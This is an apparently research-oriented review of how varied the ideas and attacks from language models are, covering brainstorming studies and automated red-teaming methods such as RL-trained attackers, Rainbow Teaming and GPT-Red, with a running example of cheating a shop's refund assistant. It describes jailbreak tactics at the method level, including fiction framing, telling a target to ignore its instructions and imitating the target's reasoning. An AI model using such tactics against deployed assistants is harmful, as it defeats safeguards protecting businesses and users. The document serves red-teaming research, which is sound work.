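Suppose the model has six ideas for cheating the refund assistant. It suggests a gift-card trick with probability 0.5 and each of the other five ideas with probability 0.1. Ten separate sessions each give one idea. An idea with probability p turns up at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^10, so the expected number of distinct ideas is:

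(1 − 0.5^10) + 5 × (1 − 0.9^10) ≈ 4.3

On average, five of the ten sessions suggest the gift card. A single session that kept a list of its ideas and never repeated one would find all six in six attempts.

Now suppose ten people work apart. Each is as predictable as the model, producing a favourite idea with probability 0.5 and each of five others with probability 0.1, but any of the six ideas is equally likely to be a given person's favourite. Each idea then has a one-in-six chance of coming from the next person, and the ten people produce on average 6 × (1 − (5/6)^10), or about 5.0, distinct ideas. The group repeats itself less than the model does because its members' favourites vary.

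### One session or many

An experiment with product ideas shows the same pattern. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compares ideas from language models with ideas from 50 business students, who each worked alone in 2021. The students had to suggest products that college students could buy for $50 or less. The researchers gave the models the same task and measured the variety of each set of ideas by mean pairwise distance. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

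| Source of the ideas | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|
| People working apart | 0.773 |
| Pool of models from four companies | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, a different persona in each session | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o, a different design constraint in each session | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, many ideas per session | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o, each idea made "bolder" twice | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per session | 0.452 |

Asking for one idea in each of many separate sessions gave the least varied set of ideas. This method is the closest equivalent to a nominal group of people, which usually does best. The comparison is imperfect because asking for a long list may itself encourage variety, whether or not the model can see its earlier ideas. Still, the gap between 0.452 and 0.679 is far larger than the uncertainty of about 0.01 in each figure.

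Separate sessions did much better when they started from different prompts. A prompt might give the model a persona, an imagined person whose point of view it should take, such as a nursing student who works night shifts. It might also set a design constraint, such as requiring the product to fold flat to fit in an envelope. Terwiesch and colleagues also tried adding a random Shakespeare sonnet to each prompt, but this raised the score only to 0.686, so the differences between prompts apparently have to be relevant to the task. More eccentric personas, including Martians, moved the ideas further from the human ones, but the ideas still formed clusters.

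Adding randomness helped less than changing the prompt. Temperature is a setting that controls how likely a model is to choose improbable words. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased GPT-4o's score from 0.618 to 0.679, and higher temperatures often produced nonsense.

The pool of models from four companies scored well, but only slightly higher than GPT-4 Turbo alone, which scored 0.756. The other three models scored 0.752, 0.752 and 0.682 alone. A team that doesn't know which model produces the most varied ideas can avoid a bad choice by mixing several, but the mixture probably won't be much better than the best single model.

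The low score for "bolder" ideas matters for any red team that plans to improve its attacks one by one. Terwiesch and colleagues took 100 ideas and asked the model to make each one bolder, then bolder again. Many of the products ended up with similar features, particularly scents. The model evidently tended to make the same kinds of changes even to ideas that had started out different, just as it tended to suggest the same products.

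### Where people and models start

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) attributes the lack of variety to two separate causes. The first is a lack of what the paper calls knowledge partitioning. Each person knows a small and unusual part of what humanity knows, so a birdwatcher and a software engineer draw on different knowledge when they think about fitness products. A model learns from millions of people's writing, but training merges it all into one set of probabilities. Further training on human preferences then favours the answers that most raters like.

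The second cause is fixation, in which early ideas restrict later ones, as they also do in people. A model writes each idea after reading those before it, so if its first idea is a smart device that tracks progress, it may go on to suggest several similar devices.

To separate the two causes, Deng and colleagues had 99 people and 99 GPT-4o sessions each suggest ten fitness products, one after another. They sorted every idea by area of fitness, psychological need and type of product, using 28 categories in all. A person's first idea shows where they start, before fixation can affect them. How quickly new categories appear over the next nine ideas shows how far they move from that starting point.

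People and models added new categories at almost the same rate, about one per idea out of a possible three, but they differed in where they started. The same experiment can therefore be used to estimate whether ten ideas cover more categories when they come from one source or from ten. Each idea fills three categories, so one source covers about 12 with ten ideas, three from the first and about one more from each of the other nine.

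| Source | Ten ideas from one person or session (estimated categories) | First ideas from ten people or sessions (average categories) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o with ordinary personas | 11 | 14.1 |

Ten people's first ideas are more varied than one person's ten ideas, but with GPT-4o, ten ideas from one session are more varied than the first ideas from ten separate sessions. Adding personas restores the human pattern. Personas work best when each of the ten sessions plays a different person, because a single session with a persona is slightly more fixated than one without.

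The most helpful personas were ordinary ones that the researchers drew at random from a large public collection, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. With these, the 99 sessions covered 208 different combinations of the three kinds of category, as many as the 99 people did. Sessions that played well-known fitness entrepreneurs covered 164, and those without a persona covered 89. Entrepreneurs may be a poor choice because people often write about them together, so the model learns to represent them similarly. The refund team might similarly get less variety from ten famous fraudsters than from a courier, a student and someone who has just moved house.

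A second experiment tried to reduce fixation with a three-step procedure. The model wrote ten short titles, revised them to be bolder and more different from each other, and then developed them into full ideas. With 83 people or sessions in each condition, the procedure raised the plain model's number of combinations from 85 to 152. Adding ordinary personas raised it to 240. People produced 196 combinations with the usual procedure and 184 with steps similar to the model's.

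This result gives some support to listing rough ideas before developing them, at least for models. However, the models wrote all ten titles at once under the new procedure, but one full idea at a time under the usual one. When Deng and colleagues applied the steps to one idea at a time, combining personas with the procedure still worked best, but its lead over personas alone was smaller.

The results also cast some doubt on the size of the human advantage. The gap between people and the plain model was two to three times as large when measured with embeddings as when measured by counting categories. Two people's suggestions to eat fruit, worded differently, had a similarity of only 0.37, while a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71. Terwiesch and colleagues had tried to rule out the effect of wording by having a model rewrite every idea, and 80% to 90% of the gap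 between people and an early version of GPT-4 remained. Both findings could be right, since rewriting doesn't remove features that many of the model's products share, such as sensors and apps.

Newer models may not solve the problem. In tests by Terwiesch and colleagues, several later models produced more varied lists than the first GPT-4, but o3-mini, from January 2025, did worse and repeatedly suggested desk organisers. Deng and colleagues repeated their experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The first ideas from ten of its sessions covered only 4.2 categories, which nearly doubled the gap with people. A red team that opens many fresh sessions with a newer model may therefore get more repetition than these experiments with GPT-4o suggest.

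### Can a larger number make up for repetition?

Generating ideas with a model takes little effort, so a team could generate so many that the rare ones appear too. Terwiesch and colleagues tested this by taking 200 of the students' ideas and measuring the distance from each to the most similar GPT-4o idea. As the number of GPT-4o ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, the average distance fell from 0.546 to 0.478, and the distance for the hardest student idea to match fell from 0.762 to 0.711.

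Generating ten times as many ideas therefore reduced the average distance by about 12% and the largest by 7%. The average was still falling at 1,000 ideas, so more would probably have reduced it further. But if a model suggests an idea in one of every thousand sessions, a team needs about 700 separate sessions for a 50% chance of seeing it. A prompt that makes the idea ten times as likely reduces that to about 70.

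The test also measures only how well the model covers ideas that students had already had, and some of those ideas may not have been worth finding. Potential customers tended to give lower ratings to student ideas that were very different from anything the model had suggested. In a set of 400 ideas, half of them from students, GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 best-rated. A company choosing one product to sell might sensibly accept less variety in return for better ideas. A red team has more reason to want unusual ideas, provided it can test them with little effort, because it needs to find failures even when only a strange request exposes them.

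### When models discuss their ideas

Each session discussed so far worked alone. Chen and colleagues studied groups of models that talk to each other, using more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics in AI. In the usual arrangement, three copies of a model discussed the topic over several rounds and then produced one proposal. For every arrangement, 50 groups worked separately on each topic. The researchers measured how much the groups' proposals differed, mainly using the Vendi score.

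Of the five kinds of group compared, those in which every member played an inexperienced researcher had the most varied proposals, with a score of 8.1 across all topics. Groups with a leader scored 6.9, groups that mixed levels of seniority 6.1, groups without special roles 5.6, and groups of experts from different fields 4.6. A model judge rated the quality of the proposals between 7.9 and 8.5 out of 10 for all five, with the experts highest and the inexperienced researchers lowest.

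Chen and colleagues conclude that authority narrows the range of ideas a group explores. In about 61% of the sessions with a leader, other members opened their remarks with phrases of agreement such as "Building on", and they opened with disagreement in fewer than 1%. Yet groups with a leader had the second-highest variety score when all topics were scored together. When each topic was scored separately, they scored 2.3, compared with 3.1 for groups without special roles. The separate scores are more relevant to a red team, which wants many ideas about one target. Seniority alone did not cause the narrowing, because senior researchers who talked as equals produced slightly more variety than junior ones.

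The experiments also tested a version of the advice to work alone first and then meet. Each model wrote its ideas without seeing the others', and then the models discussed them. Early in the discussion, these groups had more varied ideas than groups that had talked from the start, as one would expect from research on people. But their final proposals were no more varied than those from discussions in which every model could read everything from the beginning.

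| Model and role | Vendi score when everyone sees the whole discussion | Vendi score when members write alone first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 as senior researchers | 3.13 | 2.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as first-year doctoral students | 2.24 | 2.20 |
| GPT-5.1 as experts from different fields | 2.82 | 2.53 |

Among the senior researchers, writing alone first reduced variety on all 20 topics. Among the doctoral students, the difference was not statistically significant. For GPT-5.1, writing alone first was still much better than the standard discussion format, which scored 1.66. The groups in the table that wrote alone also left their leader out of the middle rounds, so the results don't isolate the effect of writing alone. They do show that keeping models apart at the start doesn't guarantee more variety at the end.

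One possible reason is that the members were copies of one model. Unlike three people writing alone, three copies may produce much the same list of ideas. Groups that combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 would avoid this. When all three models played inexperienced researchers, the mixed groups scored 3.40, compared with 2.76 for DeepSeek-V3 alone, and did better on 19 of the 20 topics. In a smaller test on five topics, mixed groups showed no such gain in that role, but they did show one when they played experts from different fields.

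Larger groups added little, so a team paying for seven models instead of three would get little for the extra money. Going from three members to seven raised the average score for a topic from 3.09 to 3.32 (7%), while the score per member fell from 1.03 to 0.47. That fall is less serious than it sounds, because each group wrote only one proposal whatever its size, so variety should not be expected to grow in proportion to membership.

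In another arrangement, the models worked in small subgroups that changed at random each round. With DeepSeek-V3, this kept critical discussion going longest. With o1-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, subgroups appeared to reduce variety. Chen and colleagues suggest that outside coordination may disrupt such a model's own reasoning. But the comparison also mixed different roles, and they present it only as an illustration.

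### Planning the directions first

A team can give separate sessions different starting points without slowing them down. Ibrahim and colleagues asked a model to name five broad directions for a task, then divided 150 separate sessions equally among those directions. For the refund assistant, the directions might be refunds to the wrong person, late refunds, double refunds, gift cards and customers' private data. Thirty sessions would work on each direction, without access to any other session's ideas.

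The researchers tested this on short stories, advertising slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects. They also tried a method that takes less compute, telling each session to make its answer "stand out from other responses" that the same task might produce. Another method, which takes more compute, generated 150 ideas, then showed each session its own idea and those of one or two others and asked for something different. The table shows how much each method raised mean pairwise distance compared with separate sessions given a plain prompt.

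| Method | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stand out" instruction alone | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Five planned directions, with the instruction | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Best method that showed sessions each other's ideas | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

Planning did at least as well as showing sessions each other's ideas and cost much less. With GPT-5.4, planning used 1.61 times as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) as the plain prompt, while showing each session two other ideas used 3.71 times as many. The instruction alone cost about 1.1 times as much as the plain prompt, so a team with little money could start there. Automatic quality scores generally did not fall, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not have people rate the results.

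Mean pairwise distance may overstate the variety of ideas from the planned directions, since it can be high even when the ideas form a few tight clusters. On nearest-neighbour distance, which is lower when ideas are near-copies, the methods that showed sessions each other's ideas did best. This would be expected if the thirty sessions in each direction still repeat the ideas most common in that direction. The refund team could give each direction to one session that keeps a running list of its ideas, but the study didn't test that combination.

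The plan can also leave out a direction. If it doesn't include delivery dates, none of the 150 sessions will receive that direction. A person who knows the shop's refund policy could check five directions in a minute, which is far easier than looking for gaps in a list of 150 ideas.

### Repeated attacks on one target

Most of these experiments used products, stories, slogans or research proposals, where a model can't be wrong about whether an idea exists. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, instead repeated real attacks, running four models 100 times each against a computer with three deliberately weak services. Every run started afresh, so each model's 100 runs were independent of one another, like separate brainstorming sessions.

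The study reports how many "unique strategies" each model used, counting each different sequence of stage labels, such as reconnaissance or an attack on the web service, as one strategy. A run that spends two steps on reconnaissance before attacking therefore counts as a different strategy from one that spends three, even if both exploit the same weakness. The table leaves out Claude Sonnet 4, which used 28 strategies, because it ran at a different temperature and server failures cut short 39 of its runs.

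| Model | Different sequences in 100 runs | Average steps per run | Runs that exploited all three services |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 24.0 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 69 | 11.8 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48 | 16.2 | 85 |

GPT-4o-mini almost never followed the same path twice, yet it exploited all three services less often than Gemini, which repeated itself much more. GPT-4o-mini's runs were also the longest, which gave them more chances to differ. The program that controlled the runs also influenced the sequences by listing the stages in its prompt and telling a model to move on if it stayed too long on the same attack.

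The differences in variety disappear if variety is measured by the number of weak services exploited. Every model exploited each of the three services in at least 42 of its 100 runs. The study can't show whether more varied paths would have exposed more kinds of failure, because there were only three to find and the prompt pointed to them.

Separate runs do make up for a model's unreliability. Qwen broke into the remote-login service in 42% of its runs. If runs are independent, the chance that five runs all fail is 0.58^5, or about 7%. Once a red team has chosen a goal, repeating the same attempt in fresh sessions can be worthwhile even though it adds little variety to the list of goals.

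Separate runs can't pass on what they learn, however. In 57% of Qwen's runs and 49% of GPT-4o-mini's, the model tried passwords it had found on one service against another, although the prompt hadn't suggested it. The other two models never did this. Qwen could see its whole history and GPT-4o-mini had longer runs, so Erdem can't say whether the cause was the model or how much earlier work it could draw on. If one session had found the password and another had been attacking the login, neither could have matched the password to the login.

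## What happens to variety when success steers the search throughout?

An automated red team can judge each attack as soon as the target replies and use the verdict to decide what to write next. Attacking models trained with reinforcement learning work this way. They resemble a group of people who judge ideas while generating them, but they receive thousands of verdicts rather than the dozen objections a group may hear.

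### How training rewards repetition

*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic loop. The judge scores a reply for harm, training makes the attacking model more likely to write attacks like the ones that scored well, and the loop starts again.

A common version, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares attacks that share a goal. The attacker writes a group of attacks, and each earns a reward, r, which in the simplest case is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then works out each attack's advantage:

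advantage = (r − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation)

Attacks with a positive advantage become more likely, and attacks with a negative one become less likely.

Suppose an attacker writes 16 messages to get a late refund from the shop's assistant. Twelve tell a hard-luck story, and six of those succeed. The other four give a false delivery date, and one succeeds. The average reward is 7/16, so each success has an advantage of about +1.13 and each failure about −0.88. These advantages add up to about +1.5 for the hard-luck stories and −1.5 for the false dates. Training therefore makes false dates less likely, even though one worked and may have exposed a different weakness.

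The next group will probably contain more stories and fewer dates. If the attacker stops writing about dates, that tactic can't earn any reward, so rewarding success alone does nothing to bring it back.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which slows this process but doesn't prevent it. In the formula that Yun and colleagues give, the ideal attacker writes attack x with a probability proportional to:

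(starting probability of x) × exp(expected score of x / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model uses two tactics equally often, and one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 60%. With β at 0.1, the ideal attacker uses the first tactic exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20, times as often as the second. The second tactic would make up only about 5% of the attacks, even though a tactic that works 60% of the time would be a serious problem for the shop.

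Raising β to 1 would keep the mix close to even, at 57% and 43%, but the attacker would hardly improve. *PISmith* (2026), which describes a system for testing defences against prompt injection, traces the problem to the penalty, which pulls the attacker back towards a general-purpose model with no knowledge of effective attacks.

*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) builds on GFlowNets, which train the attacker to write each attack with a probability proportional to its reward, rather than to maximize the average score. In the example, the two tactics would make up 60% and 40% of the attacks. In practice, Yun and colleagues found that GFlowNet attackers still concentrate on whatever is easy to find, because an attacker has to discover a tactic before it can use it in proportion to its reward.

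### An attacker that kept writing thrillers

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained an attacker and a target together at Microsoft, alternating between the two. The attacker learned to cause harmful replies, and the target learned to avoid them. A model judge scored each reply for relevance, harm and detail, and each attack for coherence and for sticking to its goal.

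In tests on a standard list of harmful requests, training raised the success rate of one attacker's single-message attacks against GPT-4.1 from 23% to 79%. But the attacker came to rely on one tactic, presenting almost every request as material for a thriller or crime novel.

Training the target reduced the success rate of attacks from 24% to 2% on one safety benchmark, but only from 39% to 26% on a set of attacks that people had used in the wild. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of attacks in training may explain the smaller reduction.

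They tried two ways to keep the attacks varied. Both acted on entropy, which here measures how unpredictable the attacker's next word is. One added a bonus for unpredictability in the first few words of an attack, where the tactic usually becomes clear. The other, called OPEFO, rebalanced each training step to keep entropy roughly constant.

| | No protection | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
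| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower means more varied wording) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean pairwise distance (higher means more varied meaning) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

OPEFO made little difference. The bonus improved both diversity scores but lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points, and a slightly larger bonus made the attacker write nonsense. The researchers read the attacks and found that the bonus had added documentaries, screenplays and training courses to the novels. Each attack still placed the harmful request inside a harmless fictional or professional setting, so the bonus had changed the wording more than the tactic.

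Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a reward for variety has to apply to tactics, not words. But their comparison did not include the attacker before training, so it can't show how much training reduced variety.

### Measuring the loss during training

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) set out to reproduce the loss of variety and measure it throughout training. The attacker was the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and the target was Phi-4-mini, a smaller model. The attacker's reward depended only on success.

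In each round, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, learned from the results, and then repeated both steps. The target then trained to refuse some of the successful attacks. Tava did three separate runs of 12 rounds, so each attacker was updated 24 times and each target 12 times.

After every update, the attacker also wrote eight attacks for each of 26 requests it had not trained on. For each request, Tava calculated the mean pairwise distance between the eight attacks, then divided the trained attacker's total by the untrained attacker's to get the share of the original diversity that the attacker retained. One request had too few valid attacks to compare, which left 25. Tava measured success on these requests against the original target, so changes in the target could not affect the score.

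| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retained after 4 rounds | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Diversity retained after 8 rounds | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Diversity retained after 12 rounds | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| First attack succeeded, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First attack succeeded, after 12 rounds | 85% | 58% | 77% |
| At least one of eight attacks succeeded, before training | 15% | 23% | 19% |
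| At least one of eight attacks succeeded, after training | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After training, the attackers were far more successful but 37% to 39% less diverse. Within eight attempts, they could cause four to six of the 26 kinds of harm before training and all 26 afterwards, so coverage rose sharply if measured by goals achieved.

Tava had fixed the list of goals in advance, so the attackers could not neglect any of them. They could choose only how to pursue each goal, so only their methods became less varied. An attacker that also chose its own goals might settle on the easiest ones in the same way.

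#### Early gains and changing tactics

Variety rose at first in both runs. In run 1, retained diversity rose to 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 for the first eight. In run 2, it reached 1.66 after two updates. Tava doesn't explain the increase. After four rounds, the attacker in run 1 was still slightly more varied than before training and already succeeded on the first attempt for 42% of requests. A team that saves its attackers at several stages could therefore use the early versions for variety and the later ones for a higher success rate.

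The most common tactic also changed. Tava used an automated method to sort successful attacks into seven families. Early in training, 53% asked for the harmful content in another format, such as a summary or a list, and 14% presented the request as fiction or a thought experiment. By the end, 16% asked for another format and 63% used fiction or a thought experiment. The most common tactic was then much the same as in the study by Bullwinkel and colleagues.

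The three runs differed more than their diversity scores suggest. The attackers in runs 1 and 3 had both retained 63% of their diversity after 12 rounds, but only the first had come to depend on one family of attacks. In run 1, the fictional approach accounted for 79% of successes at the last update. In run 3, four families each accounted for between 17% and 32%, and the mix was about as even as it had been earlier. Diversity in run 3 must therefore have fallen mainly because attacks became more alike within each family, or in some way that the seven families don't capture.

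#### How much the result can support

Part of the measured loss of diversity may come from attack length. By the end, the attacks in runs 1 and 3 were about twice as long as at the start, and longer attacks tended to have smaller distances between them even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, retained diversity was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. This suggests the loss was closer to 30% than 40%, although the comparison was rough and Tava added it after designing the experiment.

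Tava also looked at interim results before deciding when to stop. Budget was part of the reason for stopping, but Tava made the decision just after all three runs had fallen clearly below 0.75, the threshold Tava had set for a real loss. Diversity fluctuated during training, recovering from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates in run 1, so stopping at a low point can exaggerate the loss. All three runs had first dropped below 0.75 by the twelfth update, so the downward trend does not depend on the stopping point, but the final figures are less certain than their confidence intervals suggest.

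A larger limitation is that the experiment had no comparison arm. Every attacker trained for success alone, against a target that was also training, with the same technical adjustments to keep learning stable, so the experiment can't show how much each of these features contributed to the change in diversity. Diversity and success moved in opposite directions, with correlations between −0.84 and −0.91, but both also changed steadily with time, which could produce correlations like these even if neither affected the other.

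Before training, only 20 of the 624 attacks that Tava evaluated were successful, so the diversity that the attackers lost was mostly among failed attacks. A red team cares more about whether its successful attacks are varied.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) measures diversity among successful attacks and finds a smaller difference. An untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse on average than those of the best trained attackers. Among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also tended to be more diverse. Training for success can therefore reduce variety, but more successful attackers are not always less varied.

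### Paying for novelty

The most direct remedy is to keep the judge and add a novelty reward for attacks that are unlike the attacker's earlier ones. A successful attack that uses a false delivery date could then earn more than the hundredth hard-luck story.

Yun and colleagues tested a novelty reward based on the distance between the attacks' embeddings. They used attacks from each method to train targets to refuse, then measured how well those targets resisted attacks from all the methods. Targets trained on a wider range of attacks should do better. Averaged over four targets, the resistance rate was 82.9% with the novelty reward and 81.5% with success alone, a difference within the margin of error.

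The distances between the attacks were fairly large, but the attacks fell into few categories of harm, so much of the reward may have come from rewording alone.

A reward for difference can also make training less reliable. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* reports that such a reward sometimes produced attackers that were both more varied and more successful on unfamiliar goals. In other runs, training collapsed and the attackers were very poor. A team using this method would need to train several attackers and discard the failures.

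### Keeping the best attack of each kind

Another approach changes which attacks compete with each other. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) introduced an influential version. Its system keeps an archive of attacks in a grid, with ten categories of harm along one axis and ten styles of attack along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one attack.

The system repeats these steps:

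1. It picks an attack from the archive and a different cell to fill.
2. A language model rewrites the attack to fit the new cell's category and style.
3. The system discards the new attack if its wording is too close to the original.
4. The target answers the new attack, and a judge compares the reply with the one that the cell's current attack produced.
5. The attack that caused the more harmful reply keeps the cell.

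An attack therefore competes only with others of its kind. In the refund example, a false delivery date that works one time in four would keep its place no matter how well the hard-luck stories did. The system also uses its scores to choose cells with weak attacks more often, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning produces more of what already works.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the attacks in the archive succeeded against two versions of Meta's open Llama models, and 98% succeeded against two other models. These targets are now old, so the success rates matter less than the comparisons between versions of the method.

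In one comparison, removing the check for similar wording raised success from 92% to 99%. The attacks also became more alike, with self-BLEU rising from 0.42 to 0.79, because the system reused its most effective attacks in many cells. A full grid can therefore still contain a lot of repetition, and the archive needed a separate rule to prevent it.

Another comparison tested whether it helps to build on earlier attacks. The researchers used the same method to find trivia questions that a model would answer wrongly. The system filled 97% of the grid when it adapted earlier questions and 90% when it wrote each question from scratch. The adapted questions also had more varied wording. Adapting earlier questions probably widened this search because the system had to move each question to a new cell instead of improving it within its original cell.

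### Giving each attacker its own styles

Wang and colleagues combined a grid with reinforcement learning. Their system, Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming, trains several attackers at once and divides the attack styles among them. Before each attack, the system picks a category of harm and one of the attacker's styles. It periodically reassigns the styles based on which attacker uses each one most readily.

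The reward multiplies three scores, each between 0 and 1:

reward = (match with the chosen category) × (match with the chosen style) × (harm of the reply)

If an attacker uses its usual style instead of the one requested, the attack might score 0.9 for category, 0.1 for style and 0.9 for harm. The reward, their product, would be only about 0.08, even though the attack worked. The system also stores past attacks separately for each cell, so a common type can't displace a rare one.

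This table shows the share of cells that each method filled in attacks on three targets.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from example attacks only | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| The same, with instructions on which cell to fill | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning for success alone | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| GFlowNet | 81% | 75% | 79% |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 97% | 99% | 97% |

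After training for success alone, the attacker filled fewer cells on all three targets than the first-row model it started from. The sum of the harm scores across its cells stayed the same or rose, so the attacks in those cells were more harmful on average. This agrees with Tava's result, and the grid shows the loss of variety by harm and style instead of by embedding distance.

Instructions on which cell to fill added 9 to 15 percentage points without any reinforcement learning. Much of the improvement may therefore come from deciding what to attempt before writing, and less of it from having several attackers.

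The comparison favours the new system because it was trained to fill the same grid that the researchers used to score it. A cell also counts as filled if its attack does little harm. The harm scores suggest that at least some of the extra cells held harmful attacks, since the new system's total was the highest on every target. On Llama, it scored 101, compared with 89 for the GFlowNet and 64 for success alone.

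### Making old attacks stop working

Yun and colleagues presented a way to encourage variety without a list of categories at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Their method changes the target instead of the reward. The attacker trains first, and then the target trains to refuse the attacks that worked. Those attacks now earn little reward, so the attacker has to find others. The researchers also return the attacker to its original state and clear its memory of past attacks, but keep a separate record of everything it found. They do this five times by default.

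They applied the method to a GFlowNet attacker and compared it with an ordinary one. About 31% of the new attacks still succeeded against a target trained on the ordinary attacker's output, while only 0.07% of the ordinary attacks succeeded against a target trained on the new ones. The new attacks evidently covered almost everything the ordinary attacker had found, and much more.

*Active Attacks* presents this as a more than 400-fold gain, but the two figures describe different attacks on different targets, so they do not mean that the method found 400 times as many kinds of failure. In the broader test, which used attacks from all the methods, targets trained on the new attacks resisted 99.7%, compared with 91.0% for targets trained on the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks. Retraining the target added only about 6% to the training time.

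Some of the extra variety may come from how the judge scores replies. One of the published attacks asks whether it is wrong to want to hurt people, which a model could answer harmlessly. If the judge counts borderline replies as failures, the attacker can reach new categories without finding serious weaknesses.

These results seem to conflict with Tava's, because Tava's targets were also trained to refuse successful attacks, yet the attacks still became less varied. One likely reason is that the targets learned too slowly. The attackers' success rate against the changing target rose from about 4% in the first three updates to 40% in the last three, so familiar tactics kept working. Tava also never reset the attackers. Changing the target is probably not enough to keep attacks varied unless the old ones stop working.

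A company that uses another company's model may not be able to retrain it. It could get a similar effect by adding a rule that blocks each trick once the red team has found it, or by having the judge give no credit for known failures. Blocking tricks changes the system being tested, so the team would have to retry any later successful tricks on the assistant that customers use.

### Training against many targets

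Wallace and colleagues faced the same problem with GPT-Red, whose training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's recent main models. In preliminary experiments, attackers trained with a single target often settled on a narrow class of attacks. This was also more likely when the target stayed fixed while the attacker trained.

Their solution was to use many targets, especially ones that resisted different types of attack. If no single tactic works on every target, the attacker gets more reward by finding out what each one is vulnerable to. To test this, the researchers took attacks that had worked on one of nine fixed targets and tried them on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which they saw as evidence that the attacker had learned varied strategies.

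An attack's failure to transfer is only indirect evidence of variety, because small adjustments to one tactic could also make it work on one target and fail on another. Wallace and colleagues judged the diversity of the final system's attacks by reading them, and they report no diversity score. They also note that people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. The evidence for GPT-Red's success at scale is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the variety of its attacks.

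GPT-Red shows that a search guided by success can discover new tactics. Early in training, its attackers mostly told the target to ignore its instructions. Later, they began to write text that imitated the target's reasoning. This technique was new when they found it, although other researchers discovered it at about the same time. The attackers changed tactics only after the early attacks stopped working, as in Yun and colleagues' method.

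### Does a better reward make separation unnecessary?

These systems show that a red team can judge attacks throughout a search and still keep it varied. The search tends to narrow if the judge's verdict only makes successful attacks more common, but it can widen if the verdict leads to a repair that makes the attack useless or determines which attack keeps a cell.

Several of the remedies still separate parts of the process. Rainbow Teaming and Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming both choose the kind of attack before writing it, as do systems that generate their goals first. Yun and colleagues start over each round, so earlier successes have less influence on later attacks. None of these studies compares its method with a two-phase design, so they don't rule out a benefit from postponing judgment.

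Tava's figures give the rough scale of such a comparison. Each attacker wrote 36,864 attacks during training, and between about 6,400 and 12,300 of them succeeded. The untrained attacker succeeded about 3% of the time, so it would have had roughly 1,200 successes from the same number of attempts. This estimate is approximate because the 3% rate comes from different requests and a target that had not yet learned to refuse. The two-phase design would produce fewer successes, but they might include more kinds of failure.

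The answer probably depends on whether an untrained attacker would ever write the attacks that expose the undiscovered failures. Suppose it gives a false delivery date in one of every 1,000 attacks, and this works half the time. A two-phase search of 36,864 attacks would try the tactic about 37 times and succeed about 18 times, whereas an attacker trained to succeed might drop it after a few early failures. But if a tactic only appears after long training, as imitating the target's reasoning did for GPT-Red, an untrained attacker may never write it.

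A team that trains an attacker can look for both kinds of failure by generating a large batch of attacks before training begins, testing all of them, and keeping the successes from every later stage. If it keeps only the final attacker's output, it may lose failures it has already found.

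## Does choosing goals first widen what automated red teams find?

Another way to keep an attacking model from repeating the same few attacks is to write a varied list of goals first and train the model to pursue each one. This widens the search only if the model follows the goals it is given, and only to the goals on the list.

### From a goal to a reward

The explicit two-step design dates from December 2024, when Beutel and colleagues tested it at OpenAI. In the first step, a language model writes the goals. Each goal has an instruction for the attacker and a criterion that the judge uses to decide whether the attack succeeded. For the refund assistant, the instruction might be to get money back for a three-month-old order. The criterion would be that the assistant refunds an order after the thirty-day deadline.

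Writing such goals takes little work. In one prompt, the researchers gave a model two examples and asked for 200 more that are "all quite diverse". They also took an existing collection of conversations in which people had tried to get harmful replies, and had a model write an instruction and a criterion for each one.

In the second step, the attacker learns to achieve the goals. Its prompt contains a goal and a simple example attack, which typically just asks for the forbidden result. These examples almost never work, but they are as varied as the goals. In the full version, the attacker makes five attempts at each goal during training, and each attempt earns a reward:

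reward = success × closeness to the example × novelty × brevity

- Success is the judge's score for the target's reply.
- Closeness to the example counts only on the first attempt. It discourages the attacker from turning every goal into the same attack.
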